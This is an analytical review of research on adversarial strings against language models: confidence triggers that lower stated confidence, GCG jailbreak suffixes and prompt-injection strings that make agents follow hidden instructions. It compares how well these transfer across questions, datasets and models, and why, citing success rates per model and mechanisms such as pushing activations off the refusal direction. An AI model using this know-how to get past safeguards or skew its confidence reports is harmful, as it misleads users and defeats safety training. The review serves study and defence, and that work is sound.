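Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a question, an answer it had produced earlier and a request for a confidence rating. They then took the model's internal state at the token just after the answer in a low-confidence case and inserted it at the same place in a high-confidence case. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. When they stopped the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, little changed. They conclude that the model assesses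 its answer as it writes it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for a rating. They found similar evidence in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the internal state just after the answer explained 38%. A trigger could therefore lower a model's assessment of its answer without changing the token probabilities much, and this would be more than a change of wording.

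*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes verbal confidence and confidence calculated from calibrated token probabilities as partial readings of a richer internal state. The state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the first and 58% in the second. But a model doesn't necessarily use the information present at a given point. When Kumaran and colleagues altered the state just before the answer, stated confidence didn't change.

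These methods could help test a trigger on Llama-3-8B, whose weights are public. If the trigger lowered the assessment stored after the answer, it would have changed how the model evaluates its answer. If the assessment stayed the same and only the final number fell, priming or an instruction would be a more likely explanation. The result could still be ambiguous, because a string in the system prompt can affect every later step.

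Another test is whether the trigger changes the model's behaviour. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models stated their confidence in an answer and later chose whether to commit to it or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A trigger should therefore make a model abstain more often if it lowers the model's certainty, but not if it lowers only the stated number.

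Other research suggests that added text should have the most effect on topics the model knows little about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that models are suggestible on such topics, so that mentioning a claim is enough to raise their confidence in it. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to 1980 when asked about that year, and also 60% to 1990 when asked about 1990.

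The researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-8B with 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, they had the model judge ten possible answers separately, then added up its confidence in them, giving less weight to answers that overlapped. They measured confidence by the probability of "yes" when they asked whether an answer was correct, rather than by a written percentage. The totals were higher on average for questions the model had got wrong. If triggers work in a similar way, they should lower confidence most on the questions the model knows least about.

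Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing a model's confidence in one answer by its total confidence in all the competing answers. In the birth-year example, the total for the two years is 120%, so each 60% becomes 50%. This correction might also cancel the effect of some triggers. If a trigger lowered both figures to 54%, the total would be 108% and the corrected score would still be 50%. But the method makes no correction when the total is below 100%. If a trigger lowered both figures to 42%, the total would be 84%, so the score would stay at 42%.

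## Do optimised strings work on questions and models they were not built for?

Confidence triggers work on questions that the search did not use, and one test suggests they also work on other datasets. Nobody appears to have tested whether a trigger built on one model lowers confidence on another. Jailbreak strings have often worked on new requests, but their results on new models have been mixed. In the most recent study, strings built on a small open model kept much of their success on larger models from the same family but nearly always failed on commercial models.

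Optimised strings need separate tests on new questions, new datasets and new models. A trigger built on medical questions may work on other medical questions but fail on legal ones because it depends on something they lack. Another may work on every topic but fail on other models because it depends on a quirk in one model's training.

### New questions

Obadinma and Zhu tested their triggers only on questions that the search had not used, so the average drops in confidence they report measure transfer to new questions. They give no matching figures for the questions used in the search, so we can't tell how much of its effect a trigger loses on new ones.

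However, the search and the test used the same four elicitation methods, with the same instructions. A trigger might do worse in a system prompt that asks for confidence in different words, as many real system prompts would.

### New datasets

Obadinma and Zhu built a fluent trigger on TruthfulQA with GPT-3.5-turbo and, in an appendix, tested it on StrategyQA and MedMCQA. They don't name the model used in this test, but the original drop they quote for comparison matches GPT-3.5-turbo's. The table compares the resulting drops in average confidence, in points, with those from triggers built on each dataset and from random words, all on GPT-3.5-turbo.

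| Dataset and method | Trigger from TruthfulQA | Dataset's own trigger | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, Base | 8.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| StrategyQA, chain-of-thought | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step | 11.0 | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| StrategyQA, self-consistency | 15.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| MedMCQA, Base | 9.9 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| MedMCQA, chain-of-thought | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| MedMCQA, multi-step | 6.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
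| MedMCQA, self-consistency | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.9 |

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the trigger transfers well, and the figures support this. It lowered confidence more than the dataset's own trigger in six of the eight conditions. Its average drop was also larger, but only because of one odd result. On StrategyQA, it lowered confidence by 15.0 points with self-consistency but by 2.2 with chain-of-thought, when the two should roughly agree. It also flipped 33.8% of the right answers with self-consistency and 4.8% with chain-of-thought. Without the StrategyQA self-consistency condition, the averages are nearly equal, at 6.3 points for the transferred trigger and 6.6 for the datasets' own.

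Searching separately on each dataset therefore gained almost nothing, so an attacker would not need to know what subject a service's users will ask about. The result also fits the idea that the fluent trigger works as an instruction, since general advice about caution applies to any subject, including medicine.

Obadinma and Zhu tested transfer under favourable conditions. They chose the fluent version because they expected it to transfer better than a list of words, and they chose TruthfulQA because its triggers had worked best. They report no transfer test for the word-list triggers, which had the larger effect on Llama-3-8B. On all three datasets, the model had to answer with a letter and a percentage, so we don't know whether the trigger would work on open-ended questions.

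### New models

Obadinma and Zhu searched for triggers separately on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and they report no test of one model's trigger on the other. They call triggers a more generalisable form of attack, meaning that one string can be used with any number of prompts. It is not known whether a trigger built on a free, open model would lower a commercial model's confidence.

Both kinds of search had very different results on the two models, but they produced different strings for each model, so these results don't show how either model would respond to the other's trigger. The only direct evidence on whether optimised strings transfer between models comes from research with other aims, mostly jailbreaks.

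### The claim that jailbreak suffixes are universal

Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their triggers worked across examples and models. However, the models they attacked were trained on the same dataset, and they left the search for triggers that work on seemingly unrelated models to future work.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised with GCG on the open chat models Vicuna and Guanaco also jailbroke commercial models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If this held in general, an attacker could run a white-box search on a small model and use the resulting suffix against a company's model without seeing its weights.

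Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim more widely, on 13 open models. They repeated Zou and colleagues' search with three of the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, and built three triggers with each. They measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful replies. For example, if a model gave harmful replies to two of 25 requests without the trigger and seven with it, the rise would be 20 percentage points.

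The triggers worked on only some models. Triggers from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B, and triggers built only on Vicuna models had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

Those three models had all received safety training through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Models that had only learned to refuse by imitating example replies were generally easier to attack. OpenChat-3.5-7B was an exception, as it resisted some of the transferred triggers without any such safety training.

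Meade and colleagues then built triggers directly on the six models with preference training, singly and in pairs, but these did not transfer consistently either. Triggers built on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, although the two models are closely related. This is limited evidence against transfer, because some of these triggers had little effect even on the model they were built on. Those built on Llama-2-13B raised harmful replies on that model by an average of only 4 points. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and many searches had not found a working string by then.

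Triggers transferred much better to new requests than to new models. Meade and colleagues built triggers on 25 requests and tested them on 25 others from the same collection, then on four other collections on topics such as hate speech and political controversy. On the four models in their main results, all trained by imitation, the triggers worked better on the 25 new requests than on the original ones. They also worked well on three of the four other collections and less well on the fourth. The requests were all of similar length, so longer ones might be harder.

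Meade and colleagues reproduced some of Zou and colleagues' results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They note that OpenAI may have patched either model in the meantime. They argue that most GCG runs don't find a transferable trigger, and that a trigger from a given source fails on most other models. An attacker who can run GCG many times may therefore still succeed, but cannot count on any particular string.

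### Llama-2 suffixes on GPT-4

In a later comparison, *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) found more transfer to GPT-4. They used GCG and TAP to build attacks on Llama-2-7B and tried them on three other models, with 200 harmful requests per type of attack. TAP is a black-box method in which one language model writes attack prompts and improves them using the target's replies.

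| Model | GCG success rate | TAP success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (used to build the attacks) | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Phi-2 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 | 17.0% | 9.5% |

The GCG suffixes worked almost twice as often on GPT-4 as on Llama-2-7B, the model they were built for. Downey-Webb and colleagues take this as a sign that the suffixes exploit fundamental weaknesses shared by different models. A simpler explanation is that Llama-2-7B is unusually hard to jailbreak. Jailbreaks written by people also succeeded less often on it than on GPT-4 (1.5% compared with 4.0%). The suffixes could therefore work better on GPT-4 even if the two models don't share fundamental weaknesses.

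The exact rates are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives a GCG success rate of 0.5% on GPT-3.5, not 15.5%. Both figures must come from suffixes transferred from other models, since GCG can't run on GPT-3.5 directly, and they are hard to reconcile.

GPT-4 also judged all the replies, including its own. It agreed with human judges on 90% to 100% of GCG replies, depending on the model. These percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that people checked only about ten replies per model. Even 90% agreement allows large errors when success is rare, because if a judge wrongly counted one harmless reply in ten as harmful, a model that never complied would appear to have a 10% success rate.

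The success rates also include any harmful replies the models would have given without a suffix, whereas Meade and colleagues subtracted such replies from theirs. So the comparison is reasonable evidence that some suffixes transfer to GPT-4, but weak evidence of how often they do.

### From Qwen to newer commercial models

The best recent evidence comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), which studies prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The attack succeeds if an AI agent, while working on a user's task, carries out an instruction, such as to send an email, that is hidden in what it reads. A program checks whether the agent did so, which is less error-prone than judging the wording of a reply.

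The researchers used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. They built all the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They optimised each single-task string for one combination of user task and attacker's goal, and each universal string for 18 combinations. They then tried both types, without further optimisation, on seven other models and 20 combinations of tasks.

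| Model | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used to build the strings) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the strings kept about a third to three quarters of their success rate. The largest models have almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, so size alone did not stop the transfer. The version that reasons at length before acting was somewhat harder to attack than the ordinary version of the same size.

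The strings almost always failed on models outside the Qwen family. The one partial exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, on which universal strings succeeded in 7.7% of tests. Universal strings also did better than single-task strings on all three larger Qwen models, though only slightly on the one that reasons at length. A string that has to work on many tasks may depend less on the details of one model, but this experiment can't confirm that.

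The rates on Qwen3-4B are high because the researchers tested transfer only with strings that had already worked on that model. Across all strings and all 80 task combinations, the rates were 23.0% for single-task strings and 24.1% for universal ones, so the large advantage of single-task strings on Qwen3-4B appears only after this selection.

The researchers tested each string six times on Qwen3-4B and kept those that succeeded at least once. This selection makes sense, because a string that never worked has no effect to transfer, but it can exaggerate the drop between models. Strings with a true success rate of 10% would qualify 47% of the time, and those that qualified would show an average success rate of 21%. Some of the apparent loss on larger Qwen models could therefore come from inflated success rates on Qwen3-4B. This inflation can't explain the near-total failure on GPT-5 and Claude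 Sonnet 4.5.

The optimised tokens may not explain all of the transfer to the larger Qwen models, because every string also contained the attacker's instruction in plain words. On Qwen3-4B, such an instruction succeeded without any optimisation about 25% of the time in a workplace chat setting and 20% in a banking one, though hardly ever in the other two settings. The published transfer rates don't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the optimised tokens.

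The same study shows why new tasks and new subject areas need separate tests. The researchers used TAP to build universal injections directly against GPT-5, with tasks from office work, banking and workplace chat. The injections kept their modest success rate on new combinations of tasks from those areas, but the rate fell to zero on travel booking, which the researchers had left out of the search. But on Qwen3-4B, universal TAP injections worked almost as well on travel as on the original tasks.

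### Why the studies disagree

The studies attacked different generations of models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the commercial targets in 2023 and again in the 2025 comparison, when both were old. Only the 2026 study attacked commercial models from 2025. Its low rates probably partly reflect stronger safety training, but it didn't include GPT-4, so we can't tell whether its strings would have worked better on that model.

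Strings probably also transfer better between related models. The strings from Qwen3-4B transferred to other Qwen models. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which might help explain why its suffixes worked on GPT-3.5. But strings can fail to transfer even within a model family, as happened between the two Llama-2 models.

The researchers also measured success differently. Zou and colleagues looked for set phrases in the reply, while Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. Downey-Webb and colleagues used GPT-4, and the agent study checked what the agent had done. Tan and colleagues found with GCG that the phrase test can give much higher success rates than a judge model. An agent must also call the right tool with the right details, which is harder than writing a harmful reply.

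An attack looks stronger when it is given more attempts. A string that works 5% of the time, independently on each try, has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. In the agent study, universal TAP injections built against GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of individual tests, but at least one of four separate attempts succeeded on 30% of the task combinations. The larger figure is more relevant to a developer worried about persistent attackers.

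Researchers can also report results for either a typical trigger or the best one. When Meade and colleagues built three triggers on both Llama-2 models together, two of the triggers produced no harmful replies on those models. Suppose three triggers raise the rate of harmful replies by 0, 0 and 60 percentage points. The average increase is 20 points, and the best is 60. The best result may describe the danger better because attackers can choose which trigger to use, though the average better describes what a single search is likely to find. Meade and colleagues argue that researchers should state how many runs they made and test the resulting triggers on many models.

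The source of the strings also matters. The agent study built all its GCG strings on one model, and it acknowledges that strings optimised on several models at once might transfer better. It cites 2026 research on other search methods that reports transfer to closed models, but also a large public competition in which 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen failed on every closed model. Transferred strings might therefore achieve higher rates than those from Qwen3-4B, but its low rates are unlikely to be a fluke.

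### What this means for confidence triggers

The jailbreak results do not settle whether confidence triggers transfer between models. Jailbreaks and prompt injections must get past training designed to resist them, but that training may do nothing to stop a sentence about caution from lowering a model's stated confidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore resist transferred jailbreaks and still be sensitive to transferred confidence triggers.

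A confidence trigger can also partly succeed, unlike an attack that tries to make an agent send an email, which either works or doesn't. A trigger that loses half its effect on a new model would still lower confidence by a few points, which could matter where many scores are just above a review threshold.

The fluent triggers seem the most likely to transfer, since they read like advice that different models can follow, but a sentence about doubt evidently doesn't affect every model equally. The plain request for a low score worked on both of Obadinma and Zhu's models, while the fluent triggers built on Llama-3-8B had only a small average effect even on that model. In the agent study, injections that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B and mostly failed on GPT-5, even though both models could read them.

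Word-list triggers are less promising candidates for transfer between models. If those found on Llama-3-8B also worked well on GPT-3.5-turbo, the search on GPT-3.5-turbo must have missed effective strings of this kind. This is possible, because the search tests only a few hundred strings, but it would be unexpected.

A first test could run each model's existing triggers on the other model, with random words and the plain request for comparison. Each trigger would need 200 questions from each dataset with each elicitation method. Even if one trigger had to cover all three datasets, that would take about 2,400 model calls, a small fraction of what a single search needs. Conclusions about current systems would also require newer models and triggers from several independent searches, since any one string could be unusually effective or ineffective.

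## Why do some strings transfer and others fail?

Jailbreak suffixes that work on new requests tend to push a model's internal state away from the pattern that normally precedes a refusal. This explanation, the clearest so far, comes from tests of GCG suffixes on small open models. Researchers have also found internal directions that control how much confidence a model states. A confidence trigger might therefore work similarly, but nobody appears to have tested this.

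### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers call these numbers activations.

To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless prompts. They average each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (6, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the difference would be (5, 0), so the refusal direction would point along the first axis. Earlier research found that adding this difference to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

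Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study why some suffixes work on requests they were not built for. They took three measurements:

- Refusal connectivity is how far a request's activations lie along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is how much that figure falls when someone adds the suffix.
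- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

In the two-number example, suppose a request has activations of (8, 1). Its projection on the refusal direction, or its position along that direction, is 8. The table shows two imaginary suffixes.

| | Activations | Projection | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | (8, 1) | 8 | | |
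| With "river copper maple" | (3, 5) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| With "window pepper cloud" | (7, 13) | 7 | 1 | 12 |

The "river" suffix lowers the projection from 8 to 3, so its push is 5. The "window" suffix changes the activations more overall but hardly moves them away from refusal.

### What predicted success on new requests

Ball and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for, which made 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

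Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. To find out why, the researchers used a regression that estimates the effect of each of three measurements while holding the other two constant. A positive number in the table means that a higher value of that measurement made success more likely.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
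| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

These are changes in log-odds per one-standard-deviation increase. On Qwen, an increase of that size in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, it multiplied the odds by about 2.9, which would raise a 1% chance to about 3%. Push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more.

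Together, the measurements explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

When the researchers analysed each measurement separately, refusal connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna. It may matter more in the joint analysis because, when a suffix pushes two requests equally far from refusal, the one that started closer to refusal also ends closer to it. For example, a push of 5 moves one request from 8 to 3 and another from 10 to 5, where higher numbers are closer to refusal.

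The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When it was analysed separately, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models, but in the joint analysis its effect was negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes with a large push probably also tend to cause a large shift, so some of the effect measured for the shift in the separate analysis would have come from the push.

Ball and colleagues measured suffix push at the end of the prompt, just before the reply, for the same combination of request and suffix whose success they were predicting. A large push could therefore be partly a sign that the model is about to comply. When they changed these properties directly in experiments, the results generally supported the correlations, but suffix push still doesn't explain why one string of nonsense pushes harder than another.

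### Similar requests and different models

Ball and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a suffix built for one request to work better on requests with a similar meaning. Similarity between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, whether the researchers measured it with the model's own activations or with separate software for comparing sentences.

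They also exchanged suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred better than those built on Qwen, very few of which succeeded on Llama 3.2. On Qwen, a larger push again predicted success. On Llama 3.2, no measurement significantly predicted success, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned model. A suffix that can overcome Llama's training may be more than strong enough for Qwen. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so almost any suffix might have worked on it. Testing both sets of suffixes on a third model would help to separate these explanations.

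### Where the push might come from

Attention is one possible explanation for how a suffix produces a large push. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed in a blocking experiment that GCG suffixes act through the standard tokens just before the reply. They also studied why some suffixes work on far more requests than others.

Researchers collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it from the final and intermediate steps of 300 GCG runs. GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request. The researchers then tested each suffix on 741 harmful requests and defined its universality as the share of requests on which it worked. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

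They then measured how much of the information reaching the last token before the reply came from the suffix. At each layer, attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. The dominance score is the suffix's share of the total, counting only the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as the total. If the suffix contributes 7 units in that direction, the request 1 and the other tokens 2, the suffix's dominance score is 0.7.

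GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including human-written jailbreak instructions. In some layers, nearly all of the contribution came from the suffix and almost none from the request, an effect Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

More universal suffixes tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 at layer 20, one of the layers where the link was strongest. The correlation is moderate, so many suffixes don't fit the pattern. But it persisted when dominance was measured only in attempts the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of successful jailbreaks, as suffix push might be.

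On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 across 100 suffixes. Ben-Tov and colleagues give no correlation for Llama-3.1-8B, but they tested a defence on all three models. It weakens the strongest attention links from the user's message to the standard tokens. On prompts chosen so that 60% of the attacks worked without the defence, it reduced the success rate to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points at most.

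The attention and refusal-direction accounts fit together well. If the last tokens before the reply receive almost nothing from the request, their activations should show less sign that the request is harmful. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest this link, but neither study measured both dominance and suffix push on the same suffixes. The attention result also concerns new requests on one model, not transfer to other models.

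### Do less optimised suffixes transfer better?

A search can also fit a suffix too closely to the request it was built for. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on defending models against transferred attacks, reports evidence of this in an appendix.

Wertheizer and colleagues took 15 GCG suffixes built on five models and tested each on 29 other harmful requests, using Mistral-7B. The suffixes worked in 51.3% of tests. Those with a final loss of at least 1.5, which GCG had optimised less fully, worked in 71.3%, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. They suggest that heavy optimisation overfits a suffix to the wording of one request, while lighter optimisation finds a broader direction that works on many.

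The sample is too small to establish this. The percentages imply that only three of the 15 suffixes had a high loss. One of those three worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two worked on an average of 60%. The suffixes also came from different models and requests, so a high loss may mean that the target sentence was improbable to begin with, rather than that the search optimised the suffix less.

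Another test in the same appendix, however, does not support the idea that more optimisation harms transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues compared suffixes from different stages of the search, and found that those from the earliest stage worked on 30% of new requests and those from the end on 36%, a difference that could be chance. They also report in the main text that transfer varied little with the level of loss.

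It is also unclear whether the finding would hold on other models. With Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, suffixes almost never worked on new requests, and with Qwen1.5-14B they did so only 5.3% of the time. The 15 suffixes worked no better on requests from their own category of harm than on others, so on this point the results do agree with those of Ball and colleagues.

### Do similar models share weaknesses?

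Wertheizer and colleagues also compared 20 models to see whether suffixes transfer better between models with similar activations. Their similarity measure is high when pairs of prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It can compare models of different sizes because it doesn't require the activations themselves to match across models.

Within three model families, suffixes tended to transfer better between more similar models (rank correlation 0.91). This fits the agent study, in which strings built on a small Qwen model often worked on larger Qwen models. But between families the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes tended to transfer slightly less well between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity showed the same reversal. Shared internal structure may help explain transfer between models in the same family, but these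 figures don't support it as a general explanation.

The researchers then trained five models to process harmful requests differently from a chosen comparison model. After this training, transferred suffixes succeeded in at most 1.1% of tests. On Mistral-7B, they had previously succeeded in 36%. The researchers take this drop as evidence that shared structure makes transfer possible.

But the training also strengthened refusals directly. Without the part of the training that reduces similarity, Mistral-7B stayed about twice as similar to the comparison model on harmful requests, and still no transferred suffix worked. However, it refused many more harmless requests. Reducing similarity seems to have made the defence more usable, but it wasn't necessary for blocking the suffixes.

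### Directions for stated confidence

The refusal direction can't explain the effect of a confidence trigger, because the trigger has no refusal to overcome. The same kind of explanation would require models to have an internal direction for stated confidence, and several studies have found one.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction governed how uncertain a model's language sounded. The direction correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Adjusting the direction reduced confidently stated false answers by about 30%.

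In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked three models to state, as a percentage, how sure they were of solving various problems. They added notes to the prompt that encouraged anything from extreme doubt to high confidence. For the same question, they subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction while a model runs is called steering.

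The table shows average stated confidence on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when Miao and Ungar steered with a direction built only from mathematics problems.

| Model | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 18.7% | 76.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1% | 33.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 64.0% | 68.8% |

The direction evidently carried over from mathematics to general knowledge, although it had much less effect on Qwen. These are base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Steering the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with the base model's direction lowered stated confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%.

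Miao and Ungar also found a direction that predicts how often a model will get a question right. It was almost perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence, so an input could in principle lower the stated number without changing the model's internal signal of its accuracy.

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length before answering. They had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after every answer it proposed in its reasoning, then used the high and low ratings to build a confidence direction. Directions from five datasets were very similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (1 means identical). Steering towards low confidence lowered the ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

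Besides changing the number the models wrote, steering down along the confidence direction made them more likely to reconsider. The probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait" or "But" rose by about 0.4, and steering down from partway through the reasoning made replies about 2,500 tokens longer on average. A direction built from the reconsidering itself had little effect on the ratings.

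This is compatible with Miao and Ungar's result, because a model can act on confidence that poorly predicts its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reached a similar conclusion from models' decisions to answer or abstain.

### What this could mean for confidence triggers

These studies changed activations directly or used plainly worded notes, so none of them shows that an optimised string of words moves a model along a confidence direction. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes attacks that left the answer unchanged but shifted measures of confidence taken from the model's activations. On two of four models, the shift was large enough to reverse the ranking of answers. An optimised input can therefore disturb internal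 confidence, though an attacker has much less fine control over words than over pixels.

Fluent triggers are the most likely to work this way. Miao and Ungar defined their direction partly from activations recorded with notes about caution, and those notes resemble the sentences in ConfidenceTriggers-AutoDAN. Such sentences therefore probably have some effect along that direction. This is an inference, and it is weaker for lists of unrelated words.

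Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence changed roughly in proportion to steering strength, so if triggers push along a confidence direction, stronger pushes should lower stated confidence more. But the largest drop Obadinma and Zhu found doesn't look like the result of a steady push, because confidence fell steeply on many questions and not at all on others.

The attention account seems less likely to apply. A jailbreak suffix can succeed even when it draws attention away from most of the request, but a model needs the question to answer correctly. On GPT-3.5-turbo, fluent triggers changed only slightly more correct answers than random words did, which suggests that the model still used the question. The triggers also sit further from the reply than a jailbreak suffix does, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma bases its confidence rating mainly on the answer it has just written.

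ConfidenceTriggers is also less likely to overfit to particular questions, because it scores each string on a changing sample of them. This may help explain why the trigger built on TruthfulQA did about as well on other datasets as the triggers built on those datasets. Transfer between models could still fail. For example, two models may both have a confidence direction but respond very differently to the same amount of steering along it, as the weak effect of steering on Qwen2.5-7B suggests.

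Researchers could test this on Llama-3-8B by building a confidence direction from ordinary questions that contain no notes about caution, and measuring how far each trigger pushes the activations along it. If the size of the push predicted how far stated confidence fell on new questions, they could then cancel the push by steering the activations in the opposite direction. A trigger that still lowered stated confidence would have to work through some other mechanism.
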